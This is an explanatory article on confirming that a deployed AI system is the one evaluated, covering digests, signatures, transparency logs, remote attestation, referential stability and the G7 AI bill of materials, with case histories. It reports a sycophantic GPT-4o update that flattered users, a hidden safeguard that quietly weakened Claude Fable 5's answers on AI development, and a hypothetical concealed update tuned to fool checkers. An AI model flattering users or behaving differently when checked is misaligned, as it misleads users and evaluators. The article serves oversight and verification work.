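# Confirming that a deployed AI system is the one that was evaluated: bills of materials, signing and attestation

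## How a deployed AI system can be compared with the one that was tested

A safety evaluation of an AI system applies to one set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) running in one particular set-up. The organisations that rely on the result mostly start using the system later, on their own machines or through a hosted service, and they usually know it only by name. Engineers can link the running system to the tested one using inventories of its components (known as AI bills of materials), digital signatures on model files, records of the software build, hardware reports of the programs a machine has loaded, mathematical proofs about a computation, and statistical tests of a service's answers. Most of these methods come from ordinary software security, where people have long needed to check that they received the file they expected.

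Suppose a hospital (the operator) reads an evaluator's report that "model X" refused nearly every request for dangerous drug combinations. The hospital then buys access to a service called model X from a provider, the company that supplies or runs the model. The shared name doesn't establish that the system answering the hospital's staff is the one in the report, because the provider decides where requests to that name go and can change the destination without changing the name.

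### What makes up the tested system

The weights are only one part of what the evaluator tested. A tokenizer cuts text into the units the model processes. A system prompt gives the model instructions before each conversation, and filters screen requests or answers. The model may have tools, such as a search engine or a document store. Sampling settings control how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The system also includes the serving software, the hardware, and the routing rules that send each request to a particular machine. Hardware matters because chips differ slightly in how they round arithmetic, and a small numerical difference can occasionally change which word the model produces.

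All of this makes up the configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives nearly the same list and includes any component that "may materially affect the evaluated behavior".

The parts of an AI system can change at different stages. After the evaluator has received a file of weights, the provider can train the model further and produce a new file. During evaluation, the system may run behind a pre-release interface, with a prompt and filters that differ from those customers will get. At release, the provider packages the files, and a third-party host that offers an openly published model may compress or modify it. Launch settings take effect when a server loads the files into memory. Once the system is serving requests, the provider can edit the prompt, adjust a filter, update the serving software or redirect traffic without changing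 the weights.

Ordinary software passes through a similar chain. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) lists possible attacks at each stage: a malicious third-party package among the dependencies, a compromised compiler at the build, falsified test results, and a tampered update process at deployment.

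Most changes to a hosted AI system are probably routine. Ristea and Mavroudis take routine maintenance as their baseline, including safety improvements, capacity management and staged rollouts. A provider may also serve different configurations to different regions or account types at the same time, so two customers who use the same system name may reach different systems. Their adversarial case is a concealed update, in which the provider changes the configuration and tunes the new one to give the old answers to questions a checker is likely to ask. Whether the change is innocent or concealed, the hospital is left with a report that no longer describes the system in use.

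### Digests, signatures and public logs

The basic tool is the digest, a fixed-length string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives what NIST, the US standards agency, calls a "completely different message digest". Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so two parties can check whether they have the same model, even one of several hundred gigabytes, by comparing the digest's 64 hexadecimal characters.

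A digest does not show who computed it, but a digital signature can identify who signed it. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over the digest and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. To find out whose key it is, the checker needs a certificate, which links the public key to a name and is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation the checker already trusts. Web browsers rely on certificates whenever they open a secure page.

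A signed statement applies the same technique to a claim, such as an evaluator's claim that "the file with this digest passed this test on this date". Supply-chain standards often call such a statement an attestation, but hardware engineers use the same word for a machine's signed report about its own software. Birkholz and colleagues quote both definitions in the supply-chain standard and advise writers to qualify the word. Here, "signed statement" has the first meaning and "remote attestation" has the second.

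Signers can lie or lose their keys, and a dishonest signer could show one statement to a regulator and another to a customer. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public record that returns a receipt for each entry, and anyone can check that no entry has been changed or removed. One common design hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single root digest remains. To show that an entry belongs to a log of eight, the log's operator supplies three intermediate digests, and the checker combines them with the entry to recompute the root. For a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about twenty. Certificate authorities already submit web certificates to such logs, and the open-source Sigstore project runs one for software.

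Birkholz and colleagues state in the same standard that registration proves only that an issuer produced a statement, and that the statement may be false. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. The log is useful because its records are permanent. An evaluator who signed a false result cannot later deny having done so, and others can find the result.

### Four digests and two changes

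Return to the hospital, and suppose first that it runs model X on its own servers, so that it has the files. At the time of the test the evaluator recorded a digest of each of four components: the weights (*w*), the system prompt (*p*), the filter (*f*) and the serving image (*s*), which is the packaged software that runs the model. The evaluator then computed one combined digest over the four, in a fixed order:

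D = H( H(*w*) ‖ H(*p*) ‖ H(*f*) ‖ H(*s*) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The evaluator signs the five values and publishes them with the report. The hospital computes the five values from its own copy and compares them with the published ones.

Between testing and deployment, somebody might have edited the system prompt or quantized the weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, so quantization lets a host run it on fewer chips. It saves space by rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value. If those values lie 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.10. Each error is small, but billions of them together can change the model's answers.

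The values below are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| Component | Recorded at the test | Only the prompt edited | Only the weights quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1ea94b | 7c1ea94b | e6398c70 (changed) |
| System prompt | 3f90d217 | a4d1680f (changed) | 3f90d217 |
| Filter | b86a05ce | b86a05ce | b86a05ce |
| Serving image | 19e4f7d3 | 19e4f7d3 | 19e4f7d3 |
| Combined | c2573e8a | 58f0b92d (changed) | 0db7415f (changed) |

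The combined digest differs in both cases, but from it alone the hospital could learn only that something had changed. The separate digests show where the change is, which is a good reason to publish all five, even though the combined one is enough for a yes-or-no check.

In the prompt case, the hospital knows that the model, filter and software are the tested ones and that the instructions are not. It cannot tell from the digest whether somebody fixed a spelling mistake or removed the instruction to refuse requests about drug combinations. If it has the text of the tested prompt, it can compare the two versions and decide whether to repeat the test. Some prompts include the current date, which would change the digest every day. The evaluator can avoid this by hashing the template before the date is added.

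Quantizing a model rounds its weights, which changes the file's digest. The hospital can't tell from the mismatch whether it has a lightly rounded copy of model X or an unrelated model from another company. It needs other evidence, such as a signed statement from whoever did the quantizing that gives the old digest, the new digest and the method. Anyone with the original weights and a repeatable method could check the statement by redoing the conversion. That would confirm only where the new file came from. Because the evaluator tested the original, a new test is needed to find out whether the rounded copy still refuses the same requests.

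The deployed system can also differ from the tested one when all four digests match. Serving software can quantize weights while loading them, so that the model in memory differs even though the file on disk is the same. The digests would reveal this only if the evaluator had included the launch settings in the serving image. The four digests also don't cover sampling settings, tools, retrieved documents or routing. An evaluator who wants to cover these has to record them too, and some, such as live search results, have no fixed content to hash.

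### Remote attestation

If the hospital uses the hosted service, it has no files to hash. It could ask the provider for the five digests, but the provider could copy them from the evaluator's report regardless of what it was running. With remote attestation, the hospital relies on a report signed by the machine's hardware instead of the provider's claim.

This requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer that protects code and data from the machine's owner. Intel and AMD both build TEEs into server processors. When a program loads into the TEE, the hardware computes a digest of it, called the measurement. The processor also holds a private key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general scheme for the IETF. One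 common version runs like this:

1. The verifier (the hospital, or somebody it trusts to check on its behalf) generates a fresh random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. The hardware joins the measurement to the nonce and signs the two together.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent.
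4. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, meaning the measurement it expects because the evaluator recorded it from the tested system.

Without the nonce, a provider could save a report from a day when the approved software was running and send it again after changing the software. The nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the verifier asked for it, but not when the hardware took the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues note in the attestation architecture that a machine may have collected the values long before it signed them, for instance at start-up, and that its state can change immediately after the report. Verifiers can ask more often to shorten the time in which a change could go unnoticed, but they cannot eliminate it.

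The measurement usually comes from a chain of programs, each measuring the next. In the architecture's example, a small program in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can measure an application. No earlier program measures the first one, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for it. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer with the signing key, because an attacker who obtained it at the factory could forge reports that pass every check.

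For an AI system, the designer has to bring the weights and the prompt into this chain. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to do this for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency publishes a signed list of approved digests for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the runtime software. These four items are similar to the hospital's, with a rubric in place of the filter. An outside verifier compares the measurement with the list without seeing the weights or the rubric. The agency also enters the list in a transparency log when it adopts the policy, so that it cannot later change the record of which configuration was correct. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list, because an agency that maintains its own reference values is partly checking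 itself. The hospital faces the same problem if its reference values come from the provider. A match would then show that the provider runs what it published, but not that the evaluator tested it.

A provider could still run the approved system on one machine, present that machine's report, and answer the hospital's questions from another, so the report has to be tied to the answers. In Bicakci's design, the TEE generates a new signing key for each session, the report authenticates that key, and the TEE uses it to sign the output.

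*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that does this by placing a digest of the user's input and the response inside the signed report. The researchers ran an open-source guardrail, a program that screens what an AI agent receives and returns, in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 attempts. When they altered a byte of the report or edited the response, verification failed in all 100 attempts of each kind. Guardrail checks and responses took 25 to 38 per cent longer than without the TEE. The machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as the small one that would have been enough without it, mainly because the whole guardrail runtime had to fit in memory.

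The same experiment shows that a valid report can leave out much of the system. The developer's agent loads after the measurement so that its design can stay secret, and the language model behind it (GPT-5.1 in the experiments) runs on an outside service. A user who checks the report learns that a particular guardrail ran, but the hardware has not measured the agent's private prompt or the model's weights.

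Under remote attestation, a change to the served configuration produces a different report if the measurement covers the part that changed. Ristea and Mavroudis write that any change does so, which seems too strong. They add that the scheme fails against a provider who controls the entire attestation infrastructure. Before relying on a matching measurement, the hospital should find out which parts of the configuration were measured.

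### When a claim stays attached to its system

So far, "the same system" has meant "the same digests". Ristea and Mavroudis define it more generally, to cover names, version numbers and other labels as well.

Resolution is a mapping *r* from identifiers to configurations. For an identifier *i*, such as "model X", *r*(*i*) is the configuration it leads to, or ⊥ if it leads nowhere. For a hosted service, the result can depend on the circumstances of the request, such as its time, region or account type, so *r*(*i*; *c*) denotes the configuration reached in circumstance *c*.

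Referential stability means that an identifier keeps referring to the same configuration. A resolution *r* is stable for an identifier *i* over a context *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. The context might be a span of time, a jurisdiction, a group of users or some combination. Because stability always depends on the context, "Model X" could be stable for one customer over an afternoon and unstable across two countries in the same hour.

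Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, has several kinds of identifiers. A branch name moves to follow the newest version. A tag marks a particular release, but it stays fixed only because people agree not to move it. A commit hash is a digest of the content, so it can't later refer to different content. Names of hosted models resemble branch names or, at best, tags. OpenAI has returned a finer-grained "fingerprint" with some answers, but Ristea and Mavroudis found that it changed too much to serve as a stable reference.

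A safety claim about the system that *i* identifies, for use in context *C*, is bound if the resolution is stable for *i* over *C* and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥. The second condition excludes identifiers that always resolve to nothing, which would satisfy the first. If either condition fails, the claim is unbound. It may still be true of the configuration the evaluator tested, but later parties cannot reliably trace the identifier to that configuration.

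The hospital needs to compare the service with the system that was evaluated. Checking only for changes since it signed its contract would miss a change the provider made the week before. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a similar problem for an auditor who tests a model through a pre-release interface and, once the provider opens it to the public, wants to know whether the released system is the audited one. The auditor cannot tell from the name alone. Researchers who fail to reproduce a published result have a related problem, because the original claim may have been wrong, their method may differ, or the system may have changed under the same name.

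Ristea and Mavroudis count a reference as unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, whereas a digest changes even if the only difference is a stray space in a prompt. An operator who requires matching digests will therefore sometimes repeat a test unnecessarily. If immaterial changes are allowed, somebody has to judge which changes are immaterial, and often the only way to know is to run the test again. Requiring matching digests looks like the better default for a high-stakes use, though it could be expensive for a service that changes every week.

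### Same system, known maker, safe system

An operator usually wants to know whether a system is the one the evaluator tested, who made it, and whether it is safe. Ristea and Mavroudis separate the first question from the third by splitting every safety claim into two parts, either of which can fail while the other holds. The substantive part is that the evaluator tested some configuration and found it to have a certain property. The referential part is that other people who use its identifier reach that same configuration.

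A matching digest shows only that the deployed system is the same as the one tested. The hospital could match all four digests of a model whose origin nobody knows. Finding out who made the model requires its provenance, the record of where an artifact came from, what went into it and who changed it. Signatures help, but a valid signature identifies the signer, who may only have repackaged somebody else's work. A company can also validly sign a model that it trained on stolen or poisoned data.

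A match between the deployed system and the tested one is evidence of safety only to the extent that the evaluator asked the right questions, tested them well, and covered the ways the hospital's patients and staff will use the system. A mismatch does not show that the system is dangerous, since the provider may have changed it to repair a fault. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and a user could have verified that it also ran on the ones it missed.

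## Model names that did not identify the system: GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's fingerprints

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new version under the same name, found that the new version flattered users, and restored the old one within a week. Other providers have also changed hosted systems without renaming them, and in several cases they have published enough dates and figures to show which system the name referred to at each point.

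### GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers, so each produced new weights.

OpenAI began rolling out the April update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on 29 April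 that free users already had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

The name GPT-4o therefore referred to at least three configurations in six days: the earlier model, the new model with its original prompt, and the new model with the edited prompt. For part of 29 April, the version a person used could depend on whether they paid.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly gone well, as had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference. The release notes also gave too little detail about the changes, as OpenAI later conceded, so even a customer who read every notice would have had trouble working out what had happened.

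Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of GPT-4o, which is only partly right. OpenAI's account is about ChatGPT, which ran its own custom GPT-4o, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out. Researchers who had tested a version labelled by date through the API, the interface that other programs use to send requests, had been working with a different model. The update may not have affected their results, but those results hadn't described ChatGPT even before the update.

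### Claude in August and September 2025

A service can also change without new training while keeping the same name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had three faults in its serving infrastructure in late summer 2025 and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming feature, a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached a wrong server, it would probably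 stay there. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

The other two faults arose from changes Anthropic deployed in the last week of August. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai characters. The other was a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

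According to Anthropic, these were all infrastructure bugs, so checking the model file's digest would probably not have revealed them. Anthropic's evaluations missed them too, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints eventually led the company to investigate.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or less, after weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Broader tests later showed that quality had fallen by 3 per cent for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

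### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic deliberately built model switching into Claude Fable 5. It released the model on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and is open only to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for signs of misuse. Anthropic said in its launch post that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would instead handle requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. It promised to inform users whenever this happened and put the share of affected sessions at under 5 per cent.

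The launch post left out a fourth kind of safeguard, which Anthropic described in the system card, a technical document published the same day. It applied to requests for help in developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the software for large training runs. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but a commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* copied it on launch day, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the same wording in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The methods included altering the prompt and using steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarised the first version of the card, gives Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than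 0.1 per cent of organisations.

After researchers objected, Anthropic replaced the hidden measures within two days. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the revision to 11 June, and a later section confirms that the initial version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

| Kind of request | From 9 June | After the revision of 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers; user informed | No change |
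| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers; user informed | No change |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers; user informed | No change |
| Frontier AI development | Fable 5 answers with reduced ability; user not informed | Opus 4.8 answers; user informed |

Some press reports confused the last two rows. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for invisibly altering answers to suspected distillation requests. But according to Anthropic's launch post and the original passage of the card, distillation attempts went visibly to Opus 4.8 from the start, and the hidden measure concerned AI development. Anthropic had disclosed that the hidden measure existed, in a document of some 300 pages, but users had no way to tell which answers it had affected.

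The table describes Anthropic's apps. According to the revised card, Anthropic's main API by default blocks the request and returns a reason instead of falling back to another model. Developers can choose to have another model answer, and the response then records the switch. The same question sent to the same model name may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 in the app and a refusal through the API.

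The system changed again within weeks. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the bypass technique that prompted the government's order, but that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. More of a programmer's ordinary questions would now go to Opus 4.8, though the name was still Fable 5. In September Anthropic loosened some of the cybersecurity restrictions and released the changed system under a new name, Fable 5.1. Its system card describes the difference.

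A visible fallback doesn't necessarily make the name Fable 5 unstable. A configuration includes filters and routing rules, so the name could consistently identify a single system made up of the new model, the classifiers and Opus 4.8. On that reading, which seems the better one, the name became unstable only when Anthropic changed the rules on 11 June and 1 July. An evaluator then has to test the whole system, including the fallback, because testing the weights alone reveals little about how Fable 5 handles a question on cybersecurity. A digest of the weights would be identical for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Anthropic considers only one of them safe for general release.

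In the system card, Anthropic reports scores of 88.0 per cent for Mythos 5 and 84.3 per cent for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, and notes that Fable 5's scores include fallback to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, another coding benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. A score from such a run published as Fable 5's would partly or wholly measure Opus 4.8. The testers could detect this because the fallback was visible, but anyone who tested the model's skill at AI development on 9 or 10 June may have measured a deliberately weakened system without knowing it.

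### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

Some OpenAI API responses include a field called system_fingerprint, which is more specific than a model name. In its documentation, OpenAI describes the value as identifying the backend configuration that served the request. It advised developers to treat a change in the value as a sign that the system had changed. If the value were a stable identifier, an evaluator could publish it with a test result, and later users could look for it in their own responses.

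To check whether this would work, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. Two of the names were general (gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o), and the other four were dated snapshots, which OpenAI presents as fixed versions. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests to one name. They took 116 measurements per name, or about two a day.

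They sent all requests from one US account at one internet address, with the same prompt and the same limit on answer length. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable word each time, and fixed the seed, the number that starts any random choices. The fingerprint can also depend on settings in the request, so they kept everything on their own side constant, which meant any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

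| Name requested | Distinct fingerprints | Share of responses with the commonest one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, snapshot of 13 May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o, snapshot of 20 November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o, snapshot of 6 August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o, general name | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1, snapshot of 14 April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1, general name | 223 | 7.2% |

Suppose an evaluator had recorded the most common fingerprint for the steadiest name, the GPT-4o snapshot of May 2024. A user comparing responses with it would have found a mismatch 81 per cent of the time, or 93 per cent for gpt-4.1. Recording the fingerprint of a single test response wouldn't help much either. If the values occur with shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, two responses picked at random match with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, which can't exceed the largest share. Even for the steadiest name, two random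 responses from the collection would therefore match less than a fifth of the time.

However, the fingerprint field evidently carries some information about which model is answering, mixed with information about something else. The general name gpt-4o and the August 2024 snapshot had 121 fingerprints in common, 94 per cent of those seen for the snapshot. This fits OpenAI's documentation, in which the general name pointed to that snapshot at the time. The two gpt-4.1 names also overlapped, with 156 fingerprints in common. The GPT-4o snapshots of May and November 2024 shared no fingerprints with any other name.

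OpenAI has not published the field's exact meaning, so nobody outside the company knows what else it tracks. The candidates Ristea and Mavroudis list are the weights, the serving software version, the hardware, and any other layer between the request and the model. If the value changes whenever OpenAI updates its software or sends a request to a different group of machines, a model with unchanged weights could easily produce 223 fingerprints in two months. The study counted fingerprints but did not test whether answers with different fingerprints differed in ways that would matter to a user.

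The evidence supports the conclusion that the field cannot identify a tested system. Ristea and Mavroudis sometimes go further, as when they write that the serving configuration "both drifts and rotates continuously". That may be true if a configuration includes every machine and software build, but they define a name as unstable only when it leads to *materially* different configurations, and the fingerprints don't show that. The results don't prove that OpenAI altered the weights of its dated snapshots, or that the snapshots began to behave differently.

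An unchanging fingerprint would be weak evidence that the model is the same, because OpenAI sets the value and could keep it constant while changing the model. An operator could record every value it sees and investigate each new one, but it couldn't tell whether the weights or only the servers had changed. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API omits it. Outsiders can also try to infer the model from its answers, but that method has limits too.

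### Three uses of a test result

Suppose that on 20 April 2025 a research group measured how often GPT-4o in ChatGPT agreed with false statements, and that a second group repeated the test on 26 April and got a much higher figure. Until OpenAI published its account, the second group could not have told whether the difference came from a new model or from a mistake in one of the studies.

Smaller faults are harder to notice. If an evaluator had sent 1,000 separate questions to Claude Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, about 8 would have gone to the wrong servers at the average rate, too few to stand out from ordinary variation. In the worst hour of 31 August, about 160 would have. Two groups using the same questions and the same model name could have got different results because they ran their tests at different hours.

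Outsiders can no longer repeat a measurement made on 9 or 10 June of the effects of Anthropic's hidden safeguard on AI development, because Anthropic has withdrawn the safeguard. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that independent replication matters most for high-risk subjects, such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Fable 5 hands over to another model on these same subjects, so an evaluator has to record which model gave each answer.

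An auditor's certificate is meant to hold until the system changes, which works only if someone finds out about the change. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it announced the new classifier and gave a date, so an auditor who had measured the rate of wrongly blocked coding requests in June would know to measure it again. OpenAI gave no such notice of the GPT-4o update. The law attaches duties to some changes, but those duties don't help an auditor who doesn't know that a change has happened.

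Without reliable notice of changes, the auditor can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later use as possibly uncertified. Ristea and Mavroudis call both options costly. A fixed schedule can also miss a version that is deployed only briefly. The sycophantic GPT-4o was in service for about five days, so a one-day audit every three months would have had roughly a one in twenty chance of coinciding with it.

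The same uncertainty can obstruct an investigation after a failure. In late December 2025, people reported that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI correct the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. A regulator who tests Grok today and finds no such images can't tell from the name alone whether xAI repaired the faulty version, replaced it, or sent the test requests elsewhere.

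**Carrying a result from one host to another.** Many customers use a model through a company other than its developer. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers OpenAI's models, and many hosts run openly published ones. A customer may want to rely on a test run on the developer's own service, but the host of an open model may have compressed the weights or removed safeguards. This is less likely with a closed model, though the host may still use different hardware, software and routing.

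Anthropic's faults of 2025 affected the same model differently on different platforms. The company offered Claude Sonnet 4 through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and said it aimed to give users the same quality on all of them. The share of misrouted requests reached 16 per cent overall in the worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect outside platforms. A test run on Anthropic's own API at the end of August could therefore have understated how well Sonnet 4 worked on Google's cloud, while a test on Google's cloud would have missed the faults affecting Anthropic's direct customers. Anthropic published these figures on 17 September, about six weeks after the first fault began.

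## The G7 bill of materials for AI: what it records and what it leaves out

A customer who wants to notice changes like these needs a list of the parts behind a model's name. Software companies already keep such lists for ordinary programs, called software bills of materials (SBOMs). An SBOM is a machine-readable inventory that gives the maker and version of each component in a product. Companies use SBOMs mainly for security. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, a company can search its SBOMs for the products that contain that library.

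On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group extended the idea to AI in *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Artificial Intelligence – Minimum Elements*. The cybersecurity agencies of Germany (BSI), Italy (ACN), France (ANSSI), Canada (CSE), the United States (CISA), the United Kingdom (NCSC) and Japan (NCO) wrote it with the European Commission, and Italy and Germany led the work. The group had proposed the general headings in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and its experts spent August 2025 to February 2026 deciding what should go under each one.

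The guidance is voluntary. By its own terms, it creates no requirements, standards or legislation, although laws in some countries may separately require some of the same information.

### Fifty elements in seven clusters

The guidance has 50 elements, which the authors group into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, date, format and signature |
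| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: name, version, components, data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the system, how its producer trained it, and its limits |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The data behind each model, including origin and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
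| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test scores and operational figures such as uptime |

About ten of these help an operator work out which system it has. The *model identifier* is used to look the model up in a catalogue or database. It can be a name, which somebody could later reassign, or a commit hash, which always refers to the same content. The *model version* is whatever label the producer chose. The *model producer* element can list several organisations, such as one that trained the original model and another that fine-tuned it (trained it further on more specialised data).

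The *model hash value* is a digest of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", and a separate element records the hash algorithm. The wording lets the author choose which files to hash. Large models usually come as several files, so two careful authors could hash different sets and publish different values for the same model.

A model's lineage, meaning the earlier model it descends from, has no element of its own, but an author can mention it in the *model description*. The *dataset hash* is a digest of the dataset file, with no matching element for the hash algorithm. *Infrastructure software* lists the frameworks, libraries and runtime environments the system needs.

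Two further elements describe the record itself. The *generation context* shows whether the author made it before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a runnable program. The stage matters because an inventory drawn from source code can differ from one drawn from the finished files. The *author signature* shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The author may not be the model's producer, since anyone can write an SBOM for someone else's product.

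### A specimen record

In an invented example, a developer called Base Lab openly publishes a model, Base-8B. A company called Example Health fine-tunes it on private clinic notes and supplies the resulting files to the hospital with a bill of materials. The main identity entries might look like this, with digests again shortened to eight characters.

| Element | Entry | How the hospital can check it |
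|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Address in a public model repository, ending in commit 5d2f81c0 | Another record |
| Model version | 1.2 | Another record |
| Model producer | Base Lab (pre-training); Example Health (fine-tuning) | Author's word |
| Model hash value | 4be07d19 | Recompute the digest |
| Model hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Recompute the digest |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from Base-8B, version 2.0 | Author's word |
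| Dataset hash | c90a5f72 | Author's word |
| Infrastructure software | Serving engine 0.9.2, machine-learning framework 2.8 | Another record |
| Generation context | After build | Author's word |
| Author signature | Signature by Example Health | Another record |

The hospital can run SHA-256 over its copy of the weights and compare the digest with 4be07d19. If they match, the hospital has the file that Example Health described. To learn whether an evaluator tested that file, the hospital has to find the same digest in the evaluator's report.

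The hospital can check several entries against a second source. The repository shows whether the commit exists and which version label it carries. The hospital can list the software installed on its own servers. A certificate links the signature to Example Health's name. Each check is only as reliable as its second source, and Example Health controls its own page in the repository.

The hospital can't recompute the dataset hash because the clinic notes are private. Even if Example Health published them, a matching digest would show only that the published file is the one on the list, not that the company trained the model on it. The lineage entry has the same weakness. Base Lab can confirm that Base-8B version 2.0 exists and give its digest, but it can't tell what Example Health started from. A signature on the model file would strengthen the producer entry, and a trustworthy record of the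 training run would strengthen the lineage entry.

Lineage is still useful because the hospital may have read a safety report on Base-8B. Fine-tuning produces new weights, so the hospital can tell from the lineage entry that the report describes a different model. Example Health has little reason to invent a lineage, but it might have a reason to omit one.

### The same facts in two file formats

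The G7 group specified which facts to record but not which file format to use. Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and is also an Ecma International standard. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and is an ISO standard. Both have added entries for AI.

| Fact | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The component is a model | Component of type "machine-learning-model" | "AIPackage" entry |
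| Version | "version" | "software_packageVersion" |
| Digest | "hashes" list on the component | "Hash" object on the package |
| Base model | "ancestors", under "pedigree" | Relationship to the base model's entry |
| Training data | Reference from the model card to a data component | Relationship to a dataset entry |
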